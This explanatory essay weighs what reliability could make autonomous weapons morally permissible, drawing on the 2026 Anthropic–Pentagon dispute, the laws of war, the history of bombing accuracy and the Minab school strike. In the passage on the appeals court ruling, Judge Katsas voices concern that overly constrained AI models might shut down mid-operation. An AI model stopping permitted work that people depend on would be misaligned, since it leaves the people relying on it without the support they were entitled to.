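# What Reliability Threshold Could Make Autonomous Targeting Morally Permissible

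## Autonomous weapons and the rules every attack must meet

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Navies and air forces have used simple ones for decades, mostly against missiles and radars. Software that can recognise vehicles and people has since widened the range of targets such weapons might attack. This has made more pressing the moral question of how reliable a weapon would have to be before a commander could rightly let it choose targets. The question came up in February 2026 in a public dispute between Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

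### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the disagreement began in private in the autumn of 2025, when the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction on the use of Claude and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two that had always been in its terms for the department, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. These were only contractual promises, since Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the model.

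In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", said the department had other vendors who had never raised them, and gave the company three days to agree.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded publicly two days later in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. Amodei (2026) wrote that frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. He did not object to such weapons in principle. He wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense" and that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted. He also wrote that, without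 proper oversight, fully autonomous weapons could not be relied on to exercise the critical judgment that trained troops exercise every day, and that the guardrails they would need "don't exist today". He gave no error rate and did not say what figure would have satisfied the company.

The Pentagon's case was mostly about who should decide how the military uses Claude. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Former General sees Pentagon painting 'bullseye' on Anthropic* that the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department wanted Claude "for all lawful purposes" and would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions. He said restrictions risked "jeopardizing critical military operations". He also said the military did not want to use AI "to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement". Neither he nor other officials explained in any detail what they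 did want to use the model for.

So neither side claimed to want, at least for now, the weapon they were arguing about. Anthropic wanted a contract that ruled it out, and the department refused to let a supplier write that rule. Amodei answered the charge of meddling by saying that the limits came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that Anthropic did not want to second-guess the department's operations. In a later post, *A statement from Dario Amodei*, he described the two exceptions as limits on broad areas of use that left operational decisions to the military.

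Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, once led Project Maven, the military programme for analysing drone footage with AI that Google's employees protested against in 2018. Shanahan remarked that people might expect him to take the Pentagon's side, but O'Brien reports that he called Anthropic's red lines "reasonable" and said that large language models were "not ready for prime time in national security settings", least of all for fully autonomous weapons. His experience gives this outside judgment some weight, though it is an opinion rather than a test result.

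On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government shut a firm out of defence contracts. Because Hegseth relied on two laws, the case went to two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, held that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government, though the Pentagon remained free to choose another vendor. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation made under the other law by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to act after Anthropic's refusal, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down mid-operation.

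On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the department has been replacing Claude. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that it was close to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

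Neither lawsuit depended on whether Claude, or any other model, could pick targets well enough. Amodei worried about a weapon that strikes the wrong people, while Katsas worried about a system that stops working when soldiers depend on it. A demand for "reliability" could refer to either problem, and reducing one can make the other worse.

### How wide the definition is

Amodei's objection concerned general-purpose AI models, which most autonomous weapons in service do not contain. The definition given above closely follows the one in the US directive on autonomy in weapons, which the department updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Under that definition, a weapon's autonomy depends only on whether a person has to step in again after activation, not on how intelligent the weapon is.

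The Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that US Navy ships have carried since 1980, therefore qualifies when its crew sets it to automatic. It searches for incoming missiles, tracks them and opens fire by itself, because a missile skimming the sea leaves the crew only seconds to respond. In February 1991, during an Iraqi missile attack in the Gulf, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett mistakenly targeted a cloud of radar decoys that the battleship USS Missouri had released, and some of its rounds hit the Missouri.

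Some anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals, also meet the definition. The British ALARM, now retired, could climb, hang from a parachute and wait for a radar to switch on before diving at it. Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles an area until it finds a target. It can search for hours, and no operator has to approve the radar it chooses. Other loitering munitions send video to an operator who must confirm the strike, so they fall outside the definition, though they may look much the same from the ground.

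The same distinction applies to AI-guided drones. Some carry a camera and a classifier, which is software trained on images to sort objects into kinds. A drone that dives on whatever its classifier labels a tank is an autonomous weapon. If a pilot picks out the tank on a screen and the software only holds the aim over the last few hundred metres, after jamming has cut the radio link, the drone is not autonomous in the sense used here, because a person selected the target. Amodei described the weapons in use in Ukraine as "partially autonomous" and called them vital to the defence of democracy.

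In all of these cases, people still choose the area, the time, the kind of target and whether to launch, while the weapon selects which particular object to hit and when. This makes Parnell's phrase "without human involvement" hard to interpret. If launching counts as involvement, hardly any weapon fits the phrase, and a promise to avoid such weapons would still allow a drone that chooses its own targets once a soldier has released it. If Parnell meant that a person must choose each target, the promise comes very close to what Anthropic was asking for.

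The definition is so broad that a single threshold for all autonomous weapons also looks doubtful. A gun that may fire only at fast objects approaching a warship far out at sea will seldom encounter civilians, but a drone searching a town for armed men will encounter civilians most of the time. The same rate of mistaken identification could therefore be tolerable for the gun and appalling for the drone.

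Unlike an autonomous weapon, a decision-support system proposes or ranks targets for a person, who then decides whether to strike. Amodei's statement lists intelligence analysis and operational planning among the department's uses of Claude, and Anthropic objected to neither. The difference between the two kinds of system can become small in practice. A person who approves a hundred proposals an hour has an average of thirty-six seconds for each. If the person has no way to spot a bad proposal in that time, the software has in effect chosen the target, even though it is nominally decision support.

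### Four rules for every attack

Under the Pentagon's formula, "all lawful purposes", the law sets the limits. The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and has more than 170 parties. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, though it accepts its basic rules on whom and what an attacker may strike as binding custom. Four of the treaty's articles matter most here, and they apply to rifles and drones alike.

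Under the rule of distinction in Article 48, attacks may be directed only at combatants and military objectives. Article 51 adds that civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. A classifier that detects rifles would correctly detect one carried by a herder to guard goats, but a strike on the herder would still be unlawful, because the rule depends on what the person is doing and for whom.

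Proportionality, also in Article 51, forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". An ammunition truck on an empty road is a simple case. If the same truck is parked beside a full apartment block, attacking it may be unlawful, depending on how much destroying it matters that day. It may matter a good deal if the shells are about to reach a battery that is firing, and hardly at all if a ceasefire starts in an hour. Recognizing trucks perfectly does not settle the question, because civilian harm must be weighed against military advantage, and the weapon's camera cannot show the military advantage.

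Article 57 adds duties of precaution to the other two rules. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose means and methods that keep civilian harm as low as they can. If a weapons factory employs civilians by day and is empty at night, they should attack at night if that would serve just as well. They must also call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. That last duty is hard to meet with a weapon that circles for hours out of radio contact, because conditions may change after launch and nobody can recall it. Either the weapon must detect the change itself or the commander must keep the search short enough that little is likely to change.

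Article 41 protects enemy fighters who are in the attacker's power, who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness, as long as they attempt no hostile act and do not try to escape. A soldier who drops a rifle and raises both hands stops being a lawful target. A soldier lying unconscious next to a machine gun is also protected, but in a thermal image may look very much like one taking aim.

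Engineers can measure error rates for only some of the judgments these rules require. Telling a tank from a bus is image classification, and a tester can count the mistakes. Recognising a surrender is harder, though a tester could at least stage surrenders and count the errors. Proportionality has no agreed answers to test against, since two conscientious officers may disagree about whether destroying a truck justifies the expected harm to civilians in an apartment block.

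Article 57 places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so the commander who releases an autonomous weapon still owes them and has to meet them largely in advance, by judging how the weapon will behave where and when it will be used. A commander who knows that the weapon cannot tell soldiers from civilians there may not lawfully use it, because Article 51 prohibits attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. "All lawful purposes" therefore already includes a reliability requirement. If Amodei was right about the models, much of what Anthropic refused to support would have been unlawful anyway, and the remaining dispute was over whether the maker's or the user's assessment of the models should count.

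### The question about a threshold

Whether an attack is lawful and whether it is morally permissible are separate questions. A soldier may lawfully kill a sleeping enemy conscript, but many people doubt that this is always right. The question here is moral, and the legal rules are a minimum that almost everyone accepts. Is there a measurable level of performance, for a stated task in stated conditions, at which delegating target selection to a weapon becomes permissible? Is reaching that level necessary for permissibility, sufficient, both or neither?

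A reliability level is necessary if delegation below it is always wrong. It is sufficient if delegation at or above it is permissible whatever else is true of the weapon or the war. For example, nobody who fails an eyesight test should drive, but passing is not sufficient because it does not show that a person can drive. Amodei treats reliability in roughly this way by also asking for oversight and guardrails. Someone who cares only about the number of wrongful deaths might say the necessary and sufficient level is the one at which the weapon causes no more of them than the soldiers it replaces.

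One can reasonably hold that a reliability threshold is neither necessary nor sufficient for autonomous targeting to be permissible. Someone with this view could accept a crude automatic gun on a ship in empty waters and reject a nearly faultless weapon that hunts individuals through a city, because they think permissibility depends on the setting and the kind of target rather than on reliability. People who reject all delegation of targeting to machines hold a different view. They think no level of reliability is sufficient, and any level is necessary only in the trivial sense that nothing is permissible below it or above it.

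## From area bombing to guided munitions: how better aim changed what was demanded

The idea that permission to strike depends on how well a weapon performs goes back at least to February 1923, when a commission of jurists from six countries, meeting at The Hague, finished a draft code for air warfare. Article 24, in the second part of the commission's *Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy in Time of War* (1923), allowed airmen to bomb only certain military objectives: armed forces, military works and depots, important arms factories, and transport lines in military use. Away from the land battle, if a crew could not bomb such an objective without an "undiscriminating bombardment of the civil population", "the aircraft must abstain from bombing". Near the front, crews could bomb a town if they could reasonably presume that the troops in it were important enough to justify the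 danger to civilians.

The abstention rule contains no accuracy figure, but whether it permits an attack depends on the attacker's accuracy. Suppose an arms factory stands 300 metres from a housing estate. A crew that can put its bombs within 100 metres of the aiming point may attack, but one whose bombs scatter across a mile may not, even though the factory is equally important to the war in both cases. Better aim therefore gives an attacker more permissible targets. The jurists required adequate aim for bombing a factory in a city, but they also required the target to be military.

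Governments never made the draft binding, as the Peace Palace Library notes. The treaties in force dated from 1907 and prohibited the bombardment of undefended places. They did not ban indiscriminate bombing of civilians in a defended town, and a garrison could be enough for a town to count as defended.

The draft's ideas still had some influence on officials. In June 1938 Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, told the House of Commons that deliberate attacks on civilians were unlawful, that airmen must be able to identify a military objective before attacking it, and that they must take reasonable care not to hit civilians nearby. In *The Gloves Will Have To Come Off*, Peter Gray, a retired air commodore, argues that legal thinking about air warfare was very mature between the wars and that the Air Ministry's debates were more nuanced than people usually admit. He still concludes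 that Britain had to win a total war and that the bombing of Germany played a vital part.

### Why the RAF aimed at whole cities

Britain's first bombing orders of the war followed Chamberlain's principles closely, sending bombers against warships and requiring crews to see what they were attacking. On 14 December 1939 twelve Wellington bombers flew to the north German coast under orders not to bomb unless they could see their targets from 2,000 feet. Cloud forced them down to 200 feet, where they could not attack, and they stayed within range of enemy guns for more than half an hour. Five failed to return and a sixth crashed on landing. Four days later German fighters met twenty-two Wellingtons in a cloudless sky, and only ten came back. Bomber Command then switched to bombing at night.

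Night bomber crews came home believing they had hit their targets, and for a long time hardly anyone checked. In the summer of 1941 D. M. Butt, a civil servant in the War Cabinet secretariat, examined more than 600 photographs that bombers had taken during their attacks. He found that about one in three of the aircraft whose crews reported attacking the target had come within five miles of it. The proportion was two in three over the French ports, one in four over Germany as a whole and one in ten over the Ruhr, the main industrial region. It was two in five under a full moon and one in fifteen under a new moon.

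These figures overstated the force's accuracy. Butt counted only aircraft that claimed to have attacked, so the share of all sorties that came within five miles of the target was lower. A circle with a five-mile radius covers nearly eighty square miles, so a crew that bombed a field could count as successful. Postwar studies supported Butt's findings. About half the bombs that Bomber Command dropped between May 1940 and May 1941 fell in open country.

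On 14 February 1942 the Air Ministry told Bomber Command to concentrate on "the morale of the enemy civil population", especially industrial workers. Sir Charles Portal, the chief of the air staff, added a note the next day to make clear that the aiming points were built-up areas and not dockyards or aircraft factories.

The British case for area bombing was that bombers could not survive over Germany by day and could not find a factory by night, when a large town was about the smallest target they had a fair chance of hitting. If Britain was going to bomb Germany, it therefore had to bomb towns, where the damage would hinder war production and might break the will of the population. The jurists of 1923 had foreseen the same difficulty and drawn the opposite conclusion, that a force unable to hit the factory should leave it alone. The two arguments differ because the British one assumed that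 Britain had to bomb Germany. In early 1942 the government had strong reasons to believe this, since the army had no way back into France and the Soviet Union was doing most of the fighting on land.

Even whole towns proved hard to hit. According to the Government of Canada's official air force history, eight raids on Cologne, Dortmund, Hamburg and Essen in April 1942 went as badly as earlier ones, and photographs rarely showed the target. It also records that in a later raid on Berlin, only five of 468 photographs were within three miles of the aiming point, yet the crews destroyed thirteen industrial works and 2,115 houses. When the target was a city, bombers could miss almost every time and still do enormous harm, so nobody could infer from poor aim that the bombing was ineffective or from heavy damage that it was accurate.

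Radio beams, airborne radar and specialist crews who marked targets with flares improved Bomber Command's aim enough for it to wreck French railway yards in the spring of 1944, though the most precise beams did not reach deep into Germany. Area attacks continued, and the raids on Dresden in February 1945 killed about 25,000 people. By then, inaccuracy was a much weaker argument for area bombing than it had been three years earlier.

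### Ford, Bell and Walzer

George Bell, the Bishop of Chichester, challenged area bombing in the House of Lords on 9 February 1944. He accepted that attacks on war industry and transport would kill civilians and did not ask the RAF to stop them. He objected to obliterating a whole town because parts of it contained military and industrial sites, which he thought abandoned any balance between means and purpose. Lord Cranborne replied for the government that the RAF was attacking German war production and did not carry out raids purely for terror.

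John C. Ford, an American Jesuit, made the fullest case for the objection later that year in "The Morality of Obliteration Bombing", an article in *Theological Studies*. He listed more than a hundred occupations whose members nobody could reasonably call combatants, and concluded that even in an industrial war most of a city's inhabitants were innocent.

Ford then considered the defence that airmen did not intend those deaths. This defence relies on the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits people to cause harm they foresee, provided that they do not intend it, that it is not the means to the good they seek, and that the good outweighs it. Ford thought area bombing failed this test because, when bombers attack a residential district to break morale, the suffering of civilians is the means. He added that the harm was certain and immense while the military gain was speculative.

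On Ford's view, the bombers' accuracy hardly affects whether area bombing is permissible. A crew that aims at a dockyard and hits houses has made a mistake, perhaps a culpable one. But a crew that aims at houses attacks the innocent, however accurate its bombsight, and being unable to hit the dockyard does not justify aiming at the houses.

Michael Walzer, an American political philosopher, was more sympathetic to the wartime argument in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He argued that a "supreme emergency" could override the immunity of civilians if the danger was imminent and exceptionally horrifying, as a Nazi victory would have been. He thought the decision to bomb cities might have been defensible while Britain had no other way to strike Germany. But that emergency ended long before the bombing reached its peak, and most of the German civilians killed in the raids died after the emergency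 ended. Many critics reject even this narrow exception, because governments at war readily believe that their own defeat would be a unique catastrophe.

Walzer's account of ordinary attacks has had a longer influence on arguments about precision. He thought double effect too easy on soldiers, who could satisfy it just by not wanting civilians to die. He therefore added that soldiers must take due care, which means trying to reduce the harm they foresee and accepting some risk to themselves to do it. He admired the Free French pilots who flew low over occupied France to bomb more accurately, at greater risk from German guns. He also described the sabotage of the heavy-water plant at Vemork in Norway, which the Allies feared would help Germany build an atomic bomb. The Allies sent commandos because bombing would endanger Norwegian civilians, and they sent them again after everyone aboard the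 gliders in the first attempt died. An American air raid on the plant later killed about twenty civilians.

Walzer thought the risk soldiers must accept varied with the target, the urgency and the available technology, and he did not say exactly how much was required. If due care depends partly on technology, then a bombing run that met the standard in 1943 could fail it in 1993, even if the crew behaved the same way and the same number of civilians died.

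### The 1977 ban on treating a city as one target

Article 51(5)(a) of Additional Protocol I addresses area bombing by classing as indiscriminate any bombardment that treats as one objective "a number of clearly separated and distinct military objectives" in a city, town or similar concentration of civilians. Suppose a city contains a barracks, a tank factory and a railway yard, with houses between them. An attacker may strike each of the three, subject to the other rules on attack, but may not bomb the whole area containing them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes in its casebook that the Protocol's rules on protecting civilians also govern air attacks on targets on land.

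The article contains no exception for an attacker whose weapons cannot hit the three sites separately, so it rules out the reasoning of 1942. A state that can hit nothing smaller than a city may not bomb the city, which is roughly what the jurists of 1923 had concluded.

The phrase "clearly separated and distinct" is open to interpretation. The American delegation took it to mean that objectives must be far enough apart for an attacker to strike each one individually. On that reading, the rule becomes stricter as weapons improve. A force that misses by 400 metres could treat two workshops a hundred metres apart as a single target, but a force that misses by ten metres would have to treat them as two.

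### Guided weapons from Vietnam to Gaza

The US Air Force began using laser-guided bombs in Vietnam in 1968. One airman points a laser at the target and the bomb steers towards the reflected light. The Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam became the standard example of what these bombs could do. From 1965 to 1968 American crews flew hundreds of sorties against it and lost eleven aircraft without bringing it down. In May 1972 fourteen Phantom jets, armed mainly with laser-guided bombs, knocked down its western span in one raid.

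Nearly half the laser-guided bombs dropped around Hanoi and Haiphong in 1972 and 1973 hit their targets directly, compared with about one in eighteen of the unguided bombs in the campaign a few years earlier. The average miss fell from 447 feet to 23. Tactics and defences had also changed between the two campaigns, so guidance may not explain all of the improvement, but it must explain most of it. Yet guided bombs made up well under 1 per cent of what the United States dropped in the war. In December 1972, B-52s attacked sites around Hanoi with unguided bombs, some of which hit the Bach Mai hospital and the crowded houses of Kham Thien street.

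During the 1991 Gulf War the Pentagon showed television audiences films of bombs flying into ventilation shafts, but only about 8 per cent of the munitions used in the campaign were guided. The Pentagon claimed a hit rate of 80 per cent for the F-117 stealth aircraft. In 1997 the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, concluded that the aircraft had hit with between 41 and 60 per cent of its bombs. Outsiders needed six years and access to official records to discover that this well-known figure was too high.

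Some of the bombs that hit their targets caused the worst losses. On 13 February 1991, two laser-guided bombs struck a bunker in the Amiriyah district of Baghdad, as their crews intended, and killed more than 400 civilians sheltering inside. The United States said it had identified the building as a military command post and did not know families were using it.

NATO's war over Kosovo in 1999 lasted 78 days. About a third of the roughly 23,000 munitions were guided, and around 500 civilians died. It was the first war in which American bombers used the JDAM, a kit that uses satellite navigation to guide an ordinary bomb to set coordinates. Crews could now bomb accurately through cloud without seeing the target, so whether a bomb hit the right building depended on whoever had supplied the coordinates.

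Guided weapons could also kill civilians when a target became unsafe to attack after the decision to attack it. On 12 April 1999 an American pilot launched a television-guided bomb at a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia. The bridge was a proper target, but a passenger train came onto it in the last seconds, too late to divert the bomb. The pilot then aimed a second bomb at the far end of the bridge, and it hit the train too. At least ten people died.

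The guided share of munitions reached 68 per cent in the 2003 invasion of Iraq (19,948 of 29,199, by the US Air Force's count). American planners also used these weapons to try to kill Iraqi leaders, whom they located partly through satellite telephones. The phones gave a position only to within about 100 metres, so although a bomb could hit a chosen house, the target might be in any of several dozen. Marc Garlasco, who worked on these strikes at the Pentagon, later said that none of about fifty strikes killed its intended target.

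The share of guided munitions fell in Gaza. CNN reported in December 2023 that, according to a US intelligence assessment, 40 to 45 per cent of the 29,000 air-to-ground munitions Israel had used by then were unguided. A modern fighter's computer releases an unguided bomb far more accurately than a crew could in 1941, and an American official told CNN that Israeli pilots were diving at their targets to improve their aim. But Israel had many guided bombs and was fighting in one of the most crowded places on earth. Many of the guided bombs were also very large, and a 2,000-pound bomb that lands within a few metres of its aiming point can still kill people hundreds of metres away.

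### Must a state use the guided weapons it owns?

No treaty explicitly requires attackers to use guided munitions. The argument for such a duty rests on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing their means and methods. If a guided and an unguided bomb are both available, and the guided one would spare a family living next to the target, choosing it looks like a feasible precaution.

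Lawyers disagreed over whether a country that has precision weapons must use them. Danielle Infeld argued after the Gulf War that the law did not oblige a country to use them merely because it had them. Stuart Belt, an American military lawyer, argued in 2000 that state practice had by then produced a customary rule requiring them in urban areas. Experts convened by Harvard University took a middle position in a 2009 manual on air and missile warfare. They recognised no specific obligation to use guided weapons, but accepted that in some situations an attacker cannot avoid indiscriminate attacks, or minimise civilian harm, without them. An attacker who has both guided and unguided bombs can use either against a tank alone in the desert, but will often have to use a guided one against a bridge beside a clinic or not attack the bridge at all.

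Opponents of a broader duty worry that it holds rich and poor states to different standards, since the same raid would be unlawful for a country with guided bombs and lawful for one without. This objection is weaker than it seems, because a state with only inaccurate bombs still may not attack where it cannot aim at the target, so it has fewer lawful attacks available. Some critics also fear that governments will avoid buying precise weapons if owning them brings extra duties. That seems unlikely to matter much, since guided bombs also save aircraft and crews.

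The more serious difficulty is limited stocks. A commander with 200 guided bombs and 2,000 targets has to keep some back, and may reasonably save them for targets among houses. Cost is a weaker reason to hold them back. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* quoted intelligence officers who said the army used unguided bombs against suspected junior militants because it did not want to waste expensive ones on them. The army denied working this way. If the officers were right, the practice was the reverse of what Article 57 requires, since a militant's rank does not affect how many neighbours a bomb will kill.

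The closest thing to an official ruling came from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In May 1999 its prosecutor, Louise Arbour, set up a committee to consider whether NATO's conduct called for a criminal investigation, and in June 2000 her successor, Carla Del Ponte, published the committee's report. The committee recommended against investigating either the campaign as a whole or any incident it examined. It did not treat the use of unguided bombs for most of the campaign as a reason to investigate.

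Critics had also attacked NATO for keeping its pilots above 15,000 feet, out of reach of most Serbian missiles. That order shifted risk from aircrews to civilians, the opposite of what Walzer's due care demands. The committee found nothing inherently unlawful in flying above the enemy's air defences. It conceded that pilots at that height might be unable to verify a target with the naked eye, but thought modern technology had allowed them to distinguish targets properly in the vast majority of cases. It stated that commanders must direct their forces to use "available technical means to properly identify targets", so an attacker who has better sensors has to use them.

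The committee's conclusions have limited value as a judgment on precision. Its members were deciding whether to investigate individuals for crimes, a much higher standard than breach of the duty of precaution, and higher still than moral fault. They worked largely from public documents and noted that NATO had answered their questions in general terms without addressing specific incidents. They could not agree whether the crew had been reckless in releasing the second bomb at Grdelica.

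### Did better aim steadily raise the standard?

History gives some support to the idea that people demand more of bombers as bombers become more capable. The Allied raids on Hamburg in the summer of 1943 killed more than 30,000 people, and the British government defended them. In 1999, about 500 civilian deaths during NATO's eleven-week bombing of Yugoslavia led to a review by an international prosecutor. This is partly because people who had seen bombs fly through a chosen window could no longer accept a destroyed street as an unavoidable by-product of attacking a factory.

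But the rise was not steady. The demand to abstain came in 1923, when bombers were at their least accurate. Governments abandoned it in 1942 because aim was poor, and did not return to it when aim improved. American bombers in the Pacific also turned to area bombing after high-altitude attacks on factories gave disappointing results, and in one night in March 1945 they burned much of Tokyo and killed at least 80,000 people. Most of the governments at the conference that banned area bombing in 1977 had no guided weapons, and memories of the world war and of Vietnam did more to produce the ban than laser guidance did. Israel's bombing of Gaza, which has killed tens of thousands of people, followed thirty years of improvement in guidance.

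Greater accuracy also loosened some restraints. The abstention rule kept attackers with poor aim from bombing a ministry or television station in the middle of a city, but attackers with good aim could add such buildings to their target lists. NATO did so in April 1999, when it bombed the headquarters of Serbian state television in Belgrade and killed sixteen people. Planners who trusted their weapons attacked more targets among civilians, so a lower risk in each strike did not guarantee a lower total risk.

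Improved aim is better described as removing an excuse. Once an air force could hit the factory, it could no longer defend bombing the whole district by citing the limits of its instruments, and had to find another justification or stop. Whether it stopped depended on courts, allies, voters and the commanders themselves. A numerical reliability threshold for autonomous weapons would likewise go out of date if it were based on current technology. Weapons law has occasionally used fixed numbers, such as the 200-metre standard that a trial court in The Hague applied to artillery, but Walzer's due care and the duty to take feasible precautions set no fixed number and require more of those who can do more.

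### Accurate strikes on the wrong building

As bombs became more accurate, mistakes in choosing targets accounted for a growing share of the remaining errors. If a list of 1,000 aiming points includes five schools or clinics mislabelled as barracks, and one bomb in four misses, hardly anyone will notice the five mistakes among 250 misses. If only one bomb in a thousand misses, there are five mistakes and one miss, and further work on the guidance system will do almost nothing for civilians. The accuracy figures from Hanoi to Baghdad measure how far bombs landed from their aiming points, not whether those points were correctly identified.

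The best-documented example is the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. On the night of 7 May 1999, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the embassy, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring about twenty other people. The bombs went where the crew had sent them, but the intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency about 300 metres away.

CIA director George Tenet explained the error to a congressional committee that July. The CIA had proposed the target, the only one it proposed in the campaign. Its officers had the target's street address but not its location, so they estimated the location from house numbers on parallel streets, a land-navigation technique too inaccurate for aiming bombs. Their maps did not show the embassy at the site it had moved to in 1996. Staff checked each target against databases of places they must not hit,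 but those databases still listed the embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer suspected something was wrong and telephoned colleagues, but nobody stopped the raid.

The checks all relied on the same out-of-date information, so passing several of them added little assurance. The United States apologised, paid $28 million for the building and $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. The Yugoslavia committee saw no case against the aircrew, who had received the wrong target, or against senior leaders, who had received wrong information from another agency. China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident. In October 1999 the British newspaper *The Observer* reported that NATO had deliberately struck the embassy because it was relaying Yugoslav military signals. The American and British governments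 denied this. Nobody disputes that the United States dropped the bombs or that they hit their aiming point. The explanation of why that point was chosen comes mainly from Tenet, whose account is supported by much more detailed evidence than the alternative.

The strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, had a similar cause and far worse consequences. It happened at about 10:45 a.m. on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes three missiles hitting the compound of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in rapid succession. Between 170 and 264 pupils were there, mostly girls aged seven to twelve, and at least 165 children, teachers and parents died. In March, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths, while later estimates put the number of children killed at about 120. Associated Press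 (2026) reported in July that there was still no complete list of the dead or count of the munitions that hit the school.

Good evidence indicates that the United States was responsible, though its government has not acknowledged it. The missile was a Tomahawk, according to Just Security. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. President Trump said in the summer that he had not read the Pentagon's report and did not think "it was us". *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cites an October Bloomberg story that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the November elections.

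How the school became a target is also fairly clear. Two weeks after the strike, Human Rights Watch (2026), citing The New York Times, reported that the building had once been part of the neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's parallel military force, and that Central Command, which ran the campaign, had drawn up the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data. In a July letter to Hegseth, the Democratic senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote that an analyst had raised concerns about the site as early as 2019 but that the military had kept revalidating it as a target. According to The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, investigators identified two central failures: officers missed the analyst's note, and the computer systems involved did not communicate with each other.

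Commanders may have had more recent warnings too. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources described alerts inside the Pentagon's target-development platform that told users to recheck old intelligence. The sources said officials bypassed the alerts for "expediency". If that is right, the failure at Minab went beyond a stale database, because people knew that some of the data was out of date and went ahead without checking it.

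Legal writers have mostly condemned the strike as a failure of precaution. Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) treats the attack on the building as deliberate, with no sign of a stray missile, but based on a mistake about what the building was. On this analysis, the proportionality rule could not have restrained the attack, because an attacker who believes that a school is a barracks sees no civilian harm to weigh. The attack almost certainly violated the duty to verify the target. Sarah Yager of Human Rights Watch said that the findings could not be "boiled down to a blameless mistake". Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, set out the law and the questions an investigation should answer, and the editor who introduced his post also asked why Iran had put a school next to a military base. That may be a fair criticism of Iran, but an attacker still has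 a duty to find out what a building is.

AI's role is less certain, and early and later accounts differ. No autonomous weapon was involved, since a Tomahawk flies to a target that people have chosen. But American forces used AI heavily in the campaign. Palantir's Maven Smart System, a decision-support platform, helped them identify priority targets and pick weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Anthropic's Claude ran inside it, although the Trump administration had, the day before the war began, ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Decoder cites earlier reports that the system suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

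None of this shows that software chose the school. The officials who spoke to The New York Times in March thought new technology was an unlikely cause and blamed ordinary human error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains why that was plausible. The base was a fixed site that would have been on Central Command's target lists for years, and people would have reviewed such targets again in the day or two before the attack. Planners mainly used AI to find unknown or moving targets.

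In September American media reported that Pentagon investigators had blamed the strike on an Iranian primary school partly on over-reliance on AI, along with poor intelligence and old images. According to a Chinese summary of those reports, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence about a target. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it. Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch.

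The March and September accounts can both be true. Software could have contributed to the strike without proposing the school as a target, if people skipped a check because they assumed the software was doing it. The September account is harder to reconcile with CNN's, in which a platform issued warnings and officials bypassed them. The two may concern different systems or different groups of staff, and only the full Pentagon report could settle that.

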